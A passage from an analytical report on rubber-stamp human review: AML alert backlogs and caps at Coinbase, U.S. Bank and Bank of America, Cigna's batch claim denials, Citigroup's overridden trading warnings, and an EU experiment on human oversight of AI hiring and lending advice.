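The order doesn't define a failed quality check, but it probably means that the contractor skipped steps or closed the alert without a good reason. It can't mean that 96% of the alerts hid a crime, because most alerts in a system like this are innocent. The failures are still serious, because nobody could tell from such a file whether the customer was innocent. The regulator found possible money laundering, potential drug trafficking and suspected child abuse material among the activity that Coinbase had initially missed because of the backlog.

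A small sample is enough to detect work this bad. If half of a contractor's clearances are faulty, a random sample of ten will include at least one faulty clearance 999 times out of 1,000. At 20 minutes each, an experienced analyst could re-examine ten alerts in under three and a half hours, and Coinbase could have done this during each contractor firm's first week. Rare mistakes need much larger samples. If one clearance in 100 is wrong, an analyst would have to re-examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding an error.

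Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million on its compliance programme within two years.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

The numbers in this example are invented. A bank's software raises 1,000 alerts a day, and a proper review takes 20 minutes on average. The bank has 40 analysts who each work six hours a day, and those 240 hours are enough to review 720 alerts. The backlog therefore grows by 280 alerts a day.

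After eleven weeks, about 15,000 alerts are waiting. If the analysts take the oldest first, a new alert will wait about 21 working days before anyone opens it, which is roughly as long as the 30-day deadline for reporting suspicious activity.

| What the bank does | Analysts | Minutes per alert | Alerts per day | Result after 100 working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 20 | 1,000 | 28,000 alerts waiting |
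| Hires analysts | 56 | 20 | 1,000 | No backlog |
| Speeds up reviews | 40 | 14.4 | 1,000 | No backlog, but a shorter review of every alert |
| Caps the alerts | 40 | 20 | 720 | No backlog, but 28,000 alerts that nobody will see |

Anyone who looks only at the backlog would think the last three options were equally good.

Without new hires, the analysts would have to average 14.4 minutes per alert to keep up. Raising their daily target from 18 alerts to 25 has the same effect as telling them to read less. Some alerts need only two minutes, so most of the time saved has to come from complicated ones, such as an alert about a customer with five accounts and a foreign holding company.

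Hiring 16 more analysts would only stop the backlog from growing. If the bank waited 100 days to act and then cleared the 28,000 old alerts over the next 100 days, it would need 72 analysts. It would need nearly three more for quality checks if they re-examined 5% of the alerts at 20 minutes each.

False positives make this worse. If 95% of the alerts are false positives, reviewing them takes the equivalent of 38 of the 40 analysts' time. An analyst who reviews 18 alerts a day finds, on average, fewer than one that deserves a report, and finding each one takes nearly seven hours of reading. At 99%, the analyst finds about one a week.

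An analyst who clears every alert unread will also be right 95% of the time. A checker who reviews 20 of those clearances only for missed cases has a 36% chance of finding none. The checker therefore also has to see whether the analyst opened the file and gave a reason that fits the facts.

### U.S. Bank limits its alerts

U.S. Bank chose to cap its alerts. In February 2018, US authorities penalised the bank and its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, for failures mainly from 2009 to 2014. Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018) puts the total penalties at $613 million.

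The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which U.S. Bancorp accepted as accurate, describes how the bank limited alerts. From 2004, the bank used monitoring software called SearchSpace, part of which scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank set the system to produce a fixed number of alerts, although it could have investigated every transaction above a certain score. The number of alerts fell from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank grew.

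Under a quota of 500, the 501st most unusual transaction gets no review, however suspicious it is. If criminals become more active one month, the bank still looks at 500 transactions and misses more of the bad ones.

The bank also ran 22 searches for particular suspicious patterns and capped alerts from the six that usually produced the most. A separate rule stopped these searches from flagging an account again within 90 days of an alert, even if the first alert had led to a report. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) cites an internal review that covered only three of the searches and concluded that the 90-day rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. In June 2013, the bank's software flagged more than 57,000 customers for their wire transfers, though some may have been counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

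For much of this period, the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. In December 2009, its anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that the bank would have 47% more suspicious activity reports and 123% more law enforcement inquiries that year than in 2007, but only 15.6% more staff. The officer called the staff "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring. Nobody replied, so the officer asked again in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two investigators.

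In July 2010, the same officer's colleagues proposed tracking subpoenas and other legal demands about customers, which they expected to produce 340 alerts a month. The officer replied that this wasn't practical until there were staff to handle the alerts.

The settlement papers contain much more criticism of the caps than of the quality of the reviews. An investigator at U.S. Bank could have reviewed every assigned alert carefully without knowing about the rest.

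### Testing just below the threshold

From at least 2007, U.S. Bank used below-threshold testing to find out what it was missing. It took samples of alerts that had fallen just short of the threshold for review, and investigators examined them as if they had qualified. If the threshold is in the right place, few of these alerts should lead to a suspicious activity report.

By October 2009, investigators had examined 47 of these alerts and filed reports on 17, or 36%. The December memo incorrectly gives the figure as 26%. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported that, over the past year, the share of alerts leading to reports had averaged between 30% and 80% for the four searches tested. FinCEN gives an overall average of 50%. At that rate, the bank would have filed about one report for every two extra alerts it examined.

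The committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank lacked the investigators to handle more alerts. The bank stopped the tests in April 2012. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of these customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who first made this argument had admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers crossed it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding reportable activity that it didn't have the resources to address.

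A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in 2012 and ordered an end to the quota of 500. In February 2013, staff replaced it with score thresholds they had chosen to produce roughly the same number. The monthly total stayed between 380 and 610. The thresholds appeared to be based on risk, and an outsider could have discovered otherwise only by asking how the bank had chosen them.

Around 2014, a consultant sampled 68 accounts that had fallen below the alert limits the year before and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them. The bank then had to re-examine old transactions, mostly from six-month periods. This produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports on transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late reports to the alert limits.

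Only about 9% of the new alerts led to a report, a far lower share than in the bank's own tests. Those tests covered only alerts close to the threshold, from four searches, while the later review also covered weaker alerts and other gaps in monitoring. A bank therefore can't assume that the rate just below its threshold holds for everything it hasn't read. The later review's rate, about one report for every 11 alerts, was still much higher than the one in 20 in the invented example.

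FinCEN had already told banks that it considered staffing-based caps on alerts reckless, and it later took action against LaFontaine, a former U.S. Bank executive. KFGO quotes FinCEN's director as saying that subordinates and regulators had warned LaFontaine that capping the alerts was "dangerous and ill-advised".

### Bank of America did much the same

Eight years after the U.S. Bank settlement, Bank of America admitted in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) that it had broken anti-money-laundering law from at least January 2018 to July 2025. The penalty was $1.2 billion, including $750 million imposed by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

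The bank's monitoring software gave points to alerts, grouped them by customer and opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. The Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) reports that the bank had set this threshold by "stakeholder judgment". Groups that scored just below 20 led to reports 38% to 45% of the time. In 2023, the bank's head of financial crimes told a manager to repeat an unfavourable test, and the second test found the system to be "working as intended". When the bank finally lowered the threshold, it found nearly 8,900 missed reports covering almost $4 billion.

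UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026) reports the bank's own estimate that its new, lower thresholds would add about 16,000 investigations a month and require 750 more employees. That is about 21 investigations per person per month, or one each working day. These are full investigations, so a bank that allowed 20 minutes for each would hire far too few people.

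According to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), the OCC found that key personnel at the bank were not properly trained to identify, investigate and report suspicious activity. The bank's internal audit had also missed long-standing problems that examiners later found.

*What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) describes the software as following fixed rules and says it is unclear whether the bank used AI. In 2024, 200,000 of the bank's alerts had no assigned investigator. Once an analyst had cleared an alert as a false positive, the system also automatically released later payments that matched the same criteria. One careless clearance could therefore let through many payments that no person saw. A bank that reuses clearances in this way should check them much more often than ordinary ones.

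Bank of America's reply, according to Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*, was that it had already spent billions of dollars on compliance and had fixed much of what was wrong. Regulators have made similar criticisms of American Express, including inexperienced staff and weak training, according to The Paypers' *American Express fined USD 350 million over AML failings*. American Express neither admitted nor denied the findings.

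### Better alerts or more analysts

There is a good case against simply hiring more analysts. If 95% of alerts are false positives, the new analysts will spend most of their time on innocent customers, and the work may become so monotonous that they stop paying attention. In the invented example, a better tool might remove half of the false positives without losing any real cases. The 40 analysts would then have 525 alerts a day and could spend 27 minutes on each. That is better than hiring 16 more people to review all 1,000 alerts for 20 minutes each, and innocent customers would face fewer questions.

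U.S. Bank made a version of this argument. In internal memoranda, it usually justified the lower quota for unusual transactions by the need to concentrate on the 22 rules, which were more likely to detect suspicious activity. That could have been sensible, but the bank also capped the busiest rules, and its tests showed that the alerts it was leaving out were valuable. Dropping a type of alert because nobody is free to read it only hides the backlog, whereas a bank improves its targeting if it drops alerts that investigations show rarely uncover suspicious activity.

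The bank can't judge this from the alerts that remain. If the better tool in the example also lost five of the 50 real cases each day, the analysts would have slightly less work and the bank would miss 500 cases in 100 days. The Legal 500 recommends that banks set an objective limit on how many real cases they are prepared to miss. Without one, a bank can decide after each test that the losses were acceptable. Bank of America had no such limit for most of the period. Its 2021 recalibration aimed for "case load reduction" and treated some loss of reports as "permissible".

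Automated triage carries the same risk. In May 2026, the OCC (2026) announced an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York. The law firm Willkie (2026) quotes the finding that the bank's triage system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that should have gone to a person. AI that clears alerts needs the same kind of testing.

Some banks may keep poor alert rules running because they fear a penalty for switching them off. The US Treasury has proposed a regulation that it says would curb overly aggressive enforcement, but Davis Polk, another law firm, says it is unclear whether the proposal would reduce banks' work much in practice.

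Below-threshold tests are a reasonable way for a bank to decide whether to raise its alert threshold or hire more investigators. If almost nothing just below the threshold leads to a report, the bank can try raising the threshold before it hires anyone. If a third or a half of those alerts do, as at U.S. Bank and Bank of America, it needs more investigators even if it also improves the software. Neither remedy would have solved the problem with Coinbase's contractors, who needed better training and supervision.

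### What adequate resources would include

Before it grows, a company should estimate how many alerts to expect and set the number of analysts accordingly. If each alert takes 20 minutes and an analyst spends six hours a day on reviews, every 18 extra alerts a day require another analyst. Coinbase's transactions grew 25-fold in under two years, so a compliance budget fixed once a year would have been out of date within months. AMLA's planned staffing guidelines may eventually help EU firms with this calculation. U.S. Bank increased the number of employees whose jobs included investigating alerts from about 30 in 2012 to 228 by the time it settled in February 2018.

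A company has to estimate the time per alert by measuring how long careful reviews take. If it uses the time its analysts currently spend, and they are already rushing, it will conclude that it has enough analysts.

Training records should show who attended, what they learned and which alerts they may clear. Coinbase could have started each contractor on one kind of alert, and only after they passed a test on old, solved cases. That would have delayed the start, but probably by less time than it took to review 52,000 alerts again.

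The people who check quality shouldn't answer to whoever has promised to meet a deadline. At Coinbase, the contractor firms checked their own work, which gave them a reason to be lenient. The OCC had asked U.S. Bank for an independent validation of its SearchSpace software, but the employee who managed the software wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign it. He assured the colleague that he was "not making any representation that you are validating anything". The manager expected outside auditors to cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

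Independent checkers also need someone to act on what they find. Coinbase's quality reviews found the problem in March 2022, but the company still told its regulator in April that the backlog was resolved. If the checkers could have stopped a contractor from clearing alerts as soon as it failed a sample, there would have been fewer alerts to redo.

Hiring and training analysts takes time, even with a generous budget. Until the new analysts are ready, a compliance team needs the power to slow the business, for example by pausing sign-ups or lowering the amounts that new customers may transfer. This costs revenue, so a compliance officer who has to ask the sales department for permission will often be refused. At Bank of America, compliance staff recommended closing one customer's accounts in 2022, after more than 100 money-laundering cases. The team managing the relationship objected that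 this was "a large and valued client", and the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead.

Analysts need some of this power in individual cases too. In April 2011, U.S. Bank's software flagged cash withdrawals from an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, a payday lender and one of the bank's two biggest customers in Kansas City. An analyst sent the branch specific questions. A branch employee replied that he was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". With the 30-day reporting deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without a report or an explanation for the withdrawals. In 2017, a federal court convicted Tucker of racketeering, wire fraud and money laundering over a lending scheme that had moved more than $2 billion through the bank.

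## Cigna and Citigroup: approvals given without reading

A company can avoid a backlog without hiring anyone if its software lets one person approve hundreds of items at once. According to former employees, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna approved rejections of patients' claims this way. A Citigroup trader in London used one click to dismiss hundreds of warnings about a mistaken order. Cigna's software compared claims with a list and Citigroup's warnings came from fixed limits, so neither case involved machine learning.

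### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had drawn up a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses, and software checked each claim against it. If the procedure didn't match the patient's diagnosis, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

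Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna's medical directors signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

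Cigna disputes the average, but one of its medical directors denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

The process probably saved money only because the doctors spent so little effort on each claim. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many small claims without review. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that it would deny 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid automatically, and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than a full review would have cost.

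One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. Cigna wrote that the test was not "medically necessary". The patient appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

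Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal against a PxDx denial, so a low number of successful appeals would be weak evidence that few denials were wrong.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. The company also said that "only a small subset" of services go through the process (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*).

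Cigna has been more specific in court. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no figure of its own. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", which seems hard to justify because the software compares two codes and sorts claims by the result.

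If Cigna's policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, and the claim lists a different one, a doctor may not need the patient's file to see that the policy excludes the test. But a letter that calls a test medically unnecessary implies that somebody considered the patient. In the vitamin D case, the reason for the test was persistent bone pain, which a diagnosis code might not have shown.

### The lawsuits and the newer laws

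Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. The court rejected this reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

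The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. It considered evidence only on whether PxDx had handled the plaintiffs' claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter on file. The plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict this, and the court found that PxDx had not handled those three people's claims. It also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves.

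A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). The remaining two still had to persuade the court to let them represent other patients. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, the parties proposed 29 October for the plaintiffs' arguments on that question. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The trial was set for 30 November 2027, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut. A court may therefore not decide for some time how long the doctors actually spent.

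California law already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Since January 2025, the state's Physicians Make Decisions Act has also required that person to consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The act covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its software isn't an algorithm. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. Neither law sets a minimum review time, but it is hard to see how a doctor could comply while signing 50 unrelated denials in ten seconds. But state insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves, which leaves many patients without these protections.

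### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Citigroup's London trading company a total of £61.6 million in May 2024. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe a mistake made on the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday.

A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created an order to sell shares worth $444 billion.

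The trader checked the size, but in a field that relied on a failed data feed. Without a price, the software multiplied the 58 million units by minus one and displayed –58,000,000, which looked like the intended value. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56, a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The rest filled another 39 screens. The trader could cancel the whole basket or click "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling through the list. Traders can dismiss soft warnings, whereas a hard block stops the order whatever they click.

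| Limit | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Whole basket above $100 million | Soft | The warning was at the bottom of the list and gave no total |
| One share order above $50 million | Soft | The trader dismissed the warnings |
| One share order above 30% of average daily trading | Soft | The trader dismissed the warnings |
| One share order above $2 billion or 200 million shares | Hard | It stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
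| Whole basket above $4 billion | Hard | It existed only in New York, and would have cancelled everything |

The PRA counted 65 hard-block messages among the 711, so the trader could dismiss the other 646. The warning about the whole basket should have been the most useful, since the intended order would not have triggered it. But because of the missing data, it showed only that the software couldn't find the total.

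A second window then appeared for final confirmation, showing 291 orders worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had meant to sell. The trader clicked "OK". It is hard to blame the long list alone, because the second window showed the actual value of the orders and very little else. The trader had already checked the size once and had just dismissed several hundred warnings, so the confirmation may have felt like a formality.

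The orders went to a program that would sell the shares gradually over the day. Further controls suspended most of the orders, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest at 09:10. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

### Why the monitoring teams didn't stop it

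Citigroup had other people watching for such mistakes. The team that normally monitored the bank's own traders' orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that mainly served outside clients. Eight minutes later, that desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them. While the market fell, the desk's staff phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why.

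A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the client desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

Only the trader who had made the mistake caught it. The others had alerts but didn't connect them with the falling market. A compliance team can have the same problem when someone fills in for a colleague. An analyst who normally handles card fraud might open a sanctions alert promptly and still not recognise what makes it urgent.

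### When a warning should be a hard block

The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013. The London desk got one on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the mistake.

Hard blocks are best for actions that are almost never legitimate. A company could set its payment software to block any transfer that exceeds its contract's value, and let only someone outside the purchasing team release it. A warning makes more sense for a payment to a new supplier, because a hard block would mostly delay honest business.

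A block also needs a sensible limit. With a $4 billion cap, a trader who meant to sell $58 million could still sell $3 billion by mistake, so the company would need useful warnings for orders below the cap. The FCA considered Citigroup's $2 billion limit on each share order too high to be effective, and the bank later cut it to $250 million. Another control suspended orders in a share after its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident.

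A hard block doesn't help much if the people it restrains can change the limit. The PRA found that traders changed the maximum order size in another Citigroup system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. Only 31 of the changes were increases, and the traders didn't know they needed permission. It would still be better if only someone outside the trading desk could change such limits and the company logged each change.

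Better warnings would have helped too. Citigroup's software could have grouped the 711 messages by type, put the basket's total value at the top and asked the trader to retype that total. If the total was missing, the software could have held the order until somebody supplied it. Similarly, an expenses tool can show the approving manager the two unusual claims first instead of listing all 60 in date order.

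### What the logs can show

An investigator checking whether someone really reviewed a case will often start with the software's logs. These can record how long each decision took, how many cases the reviewer decided at once, how often the reviewer overrode the software, and whether the reviewer opened the file. A suspicious result on any of these measures can have an innocent explanation.

| Measure | Cigna | Citigroup | Innocent explanation |
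|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 1.2 seconds on average, which Cigna disputes | About 40 seconds at most for both windows | The case was simple |
| Batch size | 50 denials at a time, according to one former doctor | 646 warnings with one click | One fact settled all the cases |
| Override rate | Not published | Every warning that the trader could dismiss | The software was usually right, or its warnings were usually irrelevant |
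| File opened | No, according to former staff | The trader didn't scroll down | The first screen contained everything relevant |

A fast decision can be correct, as with the forged passport. Individual cases can also differ widely from the average. A doctor who signs 98 claims in 0.2 seconds each and spends 50 seconds on each of two others averages 1.2 seconds per claim. That doctor still leaves 98 claims unread, but this is a different problem from a doctor who reads none.

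Checking whether review time varies with the difficulty of the case is more informative. A careful analyst will usually take longer over a customer with five foreign companies than over a duplicate alert. If both take four seconds, she probably isn't reading either. Long review times are weaker evidence of care, because the analyst may have left the case open while she was away from her desk.

Batch approval can also be legitimate. When a supplier changes its bank, payment software may flag all 60 of its unpaid invoices, and an analyst who has confirmed the new account by telephone can reasonably clear them together. Signing off on 50 patients' cases together is harder to justify because their medical histories differ.

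The override rate is particularly easy to misread. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 alerts and correctly overrule the software 18 times, giving both an override rate of 1.8%. If the software was wrong in 20 of the first reviewer's cases and 200 of the second's, the first caught 90% of the errors and the second caught 9%.

A careful reviewer can override nothing over a small number of cases. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who catches 90% of its errors has about a 16% chance of finding none in 100 cases. Over 1,000 cases, that chance is practically zero. Cigna's busiest medical director denied about 121,000 claims, so even if the list had been wrong only once in 1,000 cases, it would have produced about 121 wrong denials. But ProPublica couldn't establish how many claims the doctors approved after the software had marked them for denial, so nobody outside Cigna can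 calculate an override rate.

A high override rate can be as suspicious as a low one. At Cigna, agreeing with the software was the quickest option, so a doctor who wasn't reading would rarely override it. A Citigroup trader could complete an order most quickly by dismissing the warnings, so one who wasn't reading would have a very high override rate. An investigator therefore needs to know which option takes the least effort. Setting a target for the rate would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by overruling decisions at random.

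Records of whether the reviewer opened the file also have limits. The second doctor in the vitamin D case referred to the patient's records, but an independent reviewer overturned the doctor's decision. Conversely, a manager can reject a duplicate receipt without opening the employee's other claims.

The measures are much stronger together. If a reviewer signs 50 unrelated cases in ten seconds, opens none of the files and never disagrees, it is hard to believe that all 50 were simple. To find out whether the decisions were also wrong, a company has to re-examine some of them or plant test cases whose answers it knows.

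Someone also has to check the logs before anything goes wrong. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that overrides of soft warnings in its European trading systems were "not monitored for appropriateness". That November, after a smaller mistake on the same kind of trading desk, a trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. If a manager had checked how often and how quickly traders dismissed the pop-up, Citigroup could have redesigned it more than a year before the $444 billion order.

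## The European Commission's experiment with 1,411 recruiters and bankers

A company's logs can't show what a reviewer would have decided without the software, but researchers can find out by running an experiment in which some reviewers work without it. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran such an experiment with 1,411 recruiters and bankers to find out whether human oversight stops an AI system from discriminating. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment.

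### How the experiment worked

In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played applicants in two tasks. In the first, which stood in for a job, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could, and they averaged 61. In the second, which stood in for a loan, they decided how much to repay if a banker lent them 100 points and they turned these into 300. They could keep everything, but on average they chose to repay 108. A point was worth 4.3 cents, and applicants earned a bonus only if a recruiter or banker later picked them.

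The researchers used the results to train four models, two for hiring and two for lending, to predict who would do well. All four used age, education, income and an "interview score", which actually came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" models left out both characteristics. The researchers had first tried software that corrects for bias, but couldn't get satisfactory results when it protected gender and nationality at the same time.

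That summer, the 1,411 professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Half worked in human resources and half in retail banking, and 55% often used decision-support software at work. 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Before they started, they all said which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred.

Participants who had an AI then saw its preferences in the same format as their own. The researchers told users of the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told the others that their AI was designed to avoid this. Everyone was free to ignore the advice.

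For each applicant, the screen showed a grade for every characteristic and an overall grade, on a five-step scale from double minus to double plus. In one example, a German woman got a minus for her gender, a double plus for her income and a minus overall.

The researchers paid the professionals according to how well their chosen applicants performed, with no reward for fairness. A recruiter earned four points for each sum the chosen applicant had solved, minus a wage of 100 points, and a banker earned whatever the applicant repaid. Each professional was paid for one of their choices, which brought in about €6 for a recruiter and €4.40 for a banker on top of the participation fee.

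### Small effects and missed earnings

When the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the largest gap in the experiment, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Following the AI's grades in one choice out of ten and choosing at random in the other nine would produce the same result.

The participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, although the researchers had predicted they would be. They also rated the two as equally fair, even though they had been told which one they were using. This is discouraging for anyone who relies largely on awareness of bias to make human review effective, as Article 14 of the AI Act seems to, although the participants were warned about the AI's bias, not their own.

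Most participants would have earned more by following the AI every time. The euro figures in the table are calculated from the average results and the pay rules.

| Group | Average result of the applicants they chose | Average result if they had followed the AI | Extra pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters, generic AI | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums | €0.84 |
| Recruiters, fair AI | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums | €0.22 |
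| Bankers, generic AI | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points repaid | €0.43 |
| Bankers, fair AI | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points repaid | €0.33 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random. Their experience apparently did not help them guess who could add numbers quickly or who would repay a loan in a game. It may be more useful in their real jobs, where they can interview people and check references.

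The experiment may also overstate how well the models performed, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 applicants whom the professionals later had to choose between and didn't test them on a separate group. The training data included the answers for these applicants, so a lender that used such a model on new customers might gain less from following it.

The AI's advice changed few choices, but it made the professionals less likely to favour women. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. The researchers estimated that a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical man. The fair AI removed that advantage. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the generic AI turned it into a disadvantage. The full report is more cautious about the overall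 effect and finds the reversal specifically among male professionals. The generic AI also made Italians less likely to be chosen.

### What the reviewers brought with them

Most of the professionals already had preferences about gender and nationality. Only 17% called an applicant's gender irrelevant, and 10% called nationality irrelevant. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. Yet their answers were close to neutral on average when the researchers asked whether men or women, or Germans or Italians, were more honest, hard-working and reliable.

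Even after the researchers accounted for these stated preferences, the professionals were less likely to choose someone from the other country. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that some of the bias was unconscious. If so, a company can't rely on a questionnaire to find out which of its reviewers are prejudiced.

Some of the apparent prejudice may have been an attempt to earn more. The professionals had only six facts about each applicant, and the researchers had just asked them which gender and nationality they preferred. A recruiter who thought Germans were better at arithmetic might have used nationality as a clue. That would still be discrimination. Better information might reduce it, but would be less likely to reduce discrimination based on dislike.

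Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether accurate, unbiased advice could make a prejudiced reviewer discriminate more, and found no sign that it did. The professionals' preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. The risk would arise if, for example, a recruiter will hire a man unless the woman is better by at least two points, and she is better by one. Without advice, he might overestimate her and give her the job, but an accurate AI would prevent that mistake by showing him that the gap is only one point.

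That result also weakens one of the team's conclusions. The conference paper says that professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But a recruiter who prefers men will often agree with an AI that favours men, even if he never looks at its grades. To show that people follow the AI selectively, the researchers need evidence that it changed the choices of people who already shared its preferences more than it changed the choices of others.

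The generic AI influenced men more than women. The full report contradicts itself on which nationality was more affected by the AI's preference for Germans. According to one passage it was Italian professionals, and according to another it was German ones.

The evidence is clearer that the fair AI did not remove the reviewers' biases. German professionals were as biased against Italians with it as without it. Similarly, a compliance analyst who distrusts customers with foreign names might escalate their alerts whatever score the software gives, even if nationality has been removed from the model.

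The researchers recommend that companies make reviewers explain their overrides, and then check the overrides for bias. This would catch some prejudiced decisions, but not those in which the reviewer and the software share a prejudice, because then there is no override to check. Their other recommendation, to monitor people's final decisions as well as the software's output, is therefore more useful. A bank could compare how often its analysts escalate Italian and German customers whose alerts have similar scores. If the rates differ, it could hide the names on a sample of old cases and have someone else decide them again.

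### Why the researchers speak of algorithm aversion

The professionals rejected good advice often enough to lose money. The conference paper therefore concludes that they showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

A recruiter can reject much of an AI's advice and still be influenced by it. For example, a hypothetical recruiter sees 100 pairs of candidates, each with a man and a woman who are otherwise identical. On his own, he picks the woman 54 times. When an AI recommends the man in every pair, he picks the woman 49 times. He has rejected the advice in nearly half of the cases, but it has also changed five of his decisions, all against women.

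Those five decisions count as automation bias only if the advice was wrong, which depends on what the recruiter was supposed to achieve. The generic AI's advice was unfair to women, but it was usually right for a recruiter paid only by the applicant's results. A recruiter who followed it to earn more may have understood the AI well and decided that fairness was someone else's responsibility.

"Aversion" may also be too strong a word for what the other choices show. It suggests that people distrusted the advice because it came from a machine. The experiment could not establish this because it had no fourth group that got the same advice from a human expert.

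Some participants may not have paid much attention. Among those without AI, the applicants' characteristics and the professionals' preferences together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. Individual choices are always hard to predict, but a figure this low is consistent with a lot of guessing. The researchers did remove anyone who finished in under five minutes.

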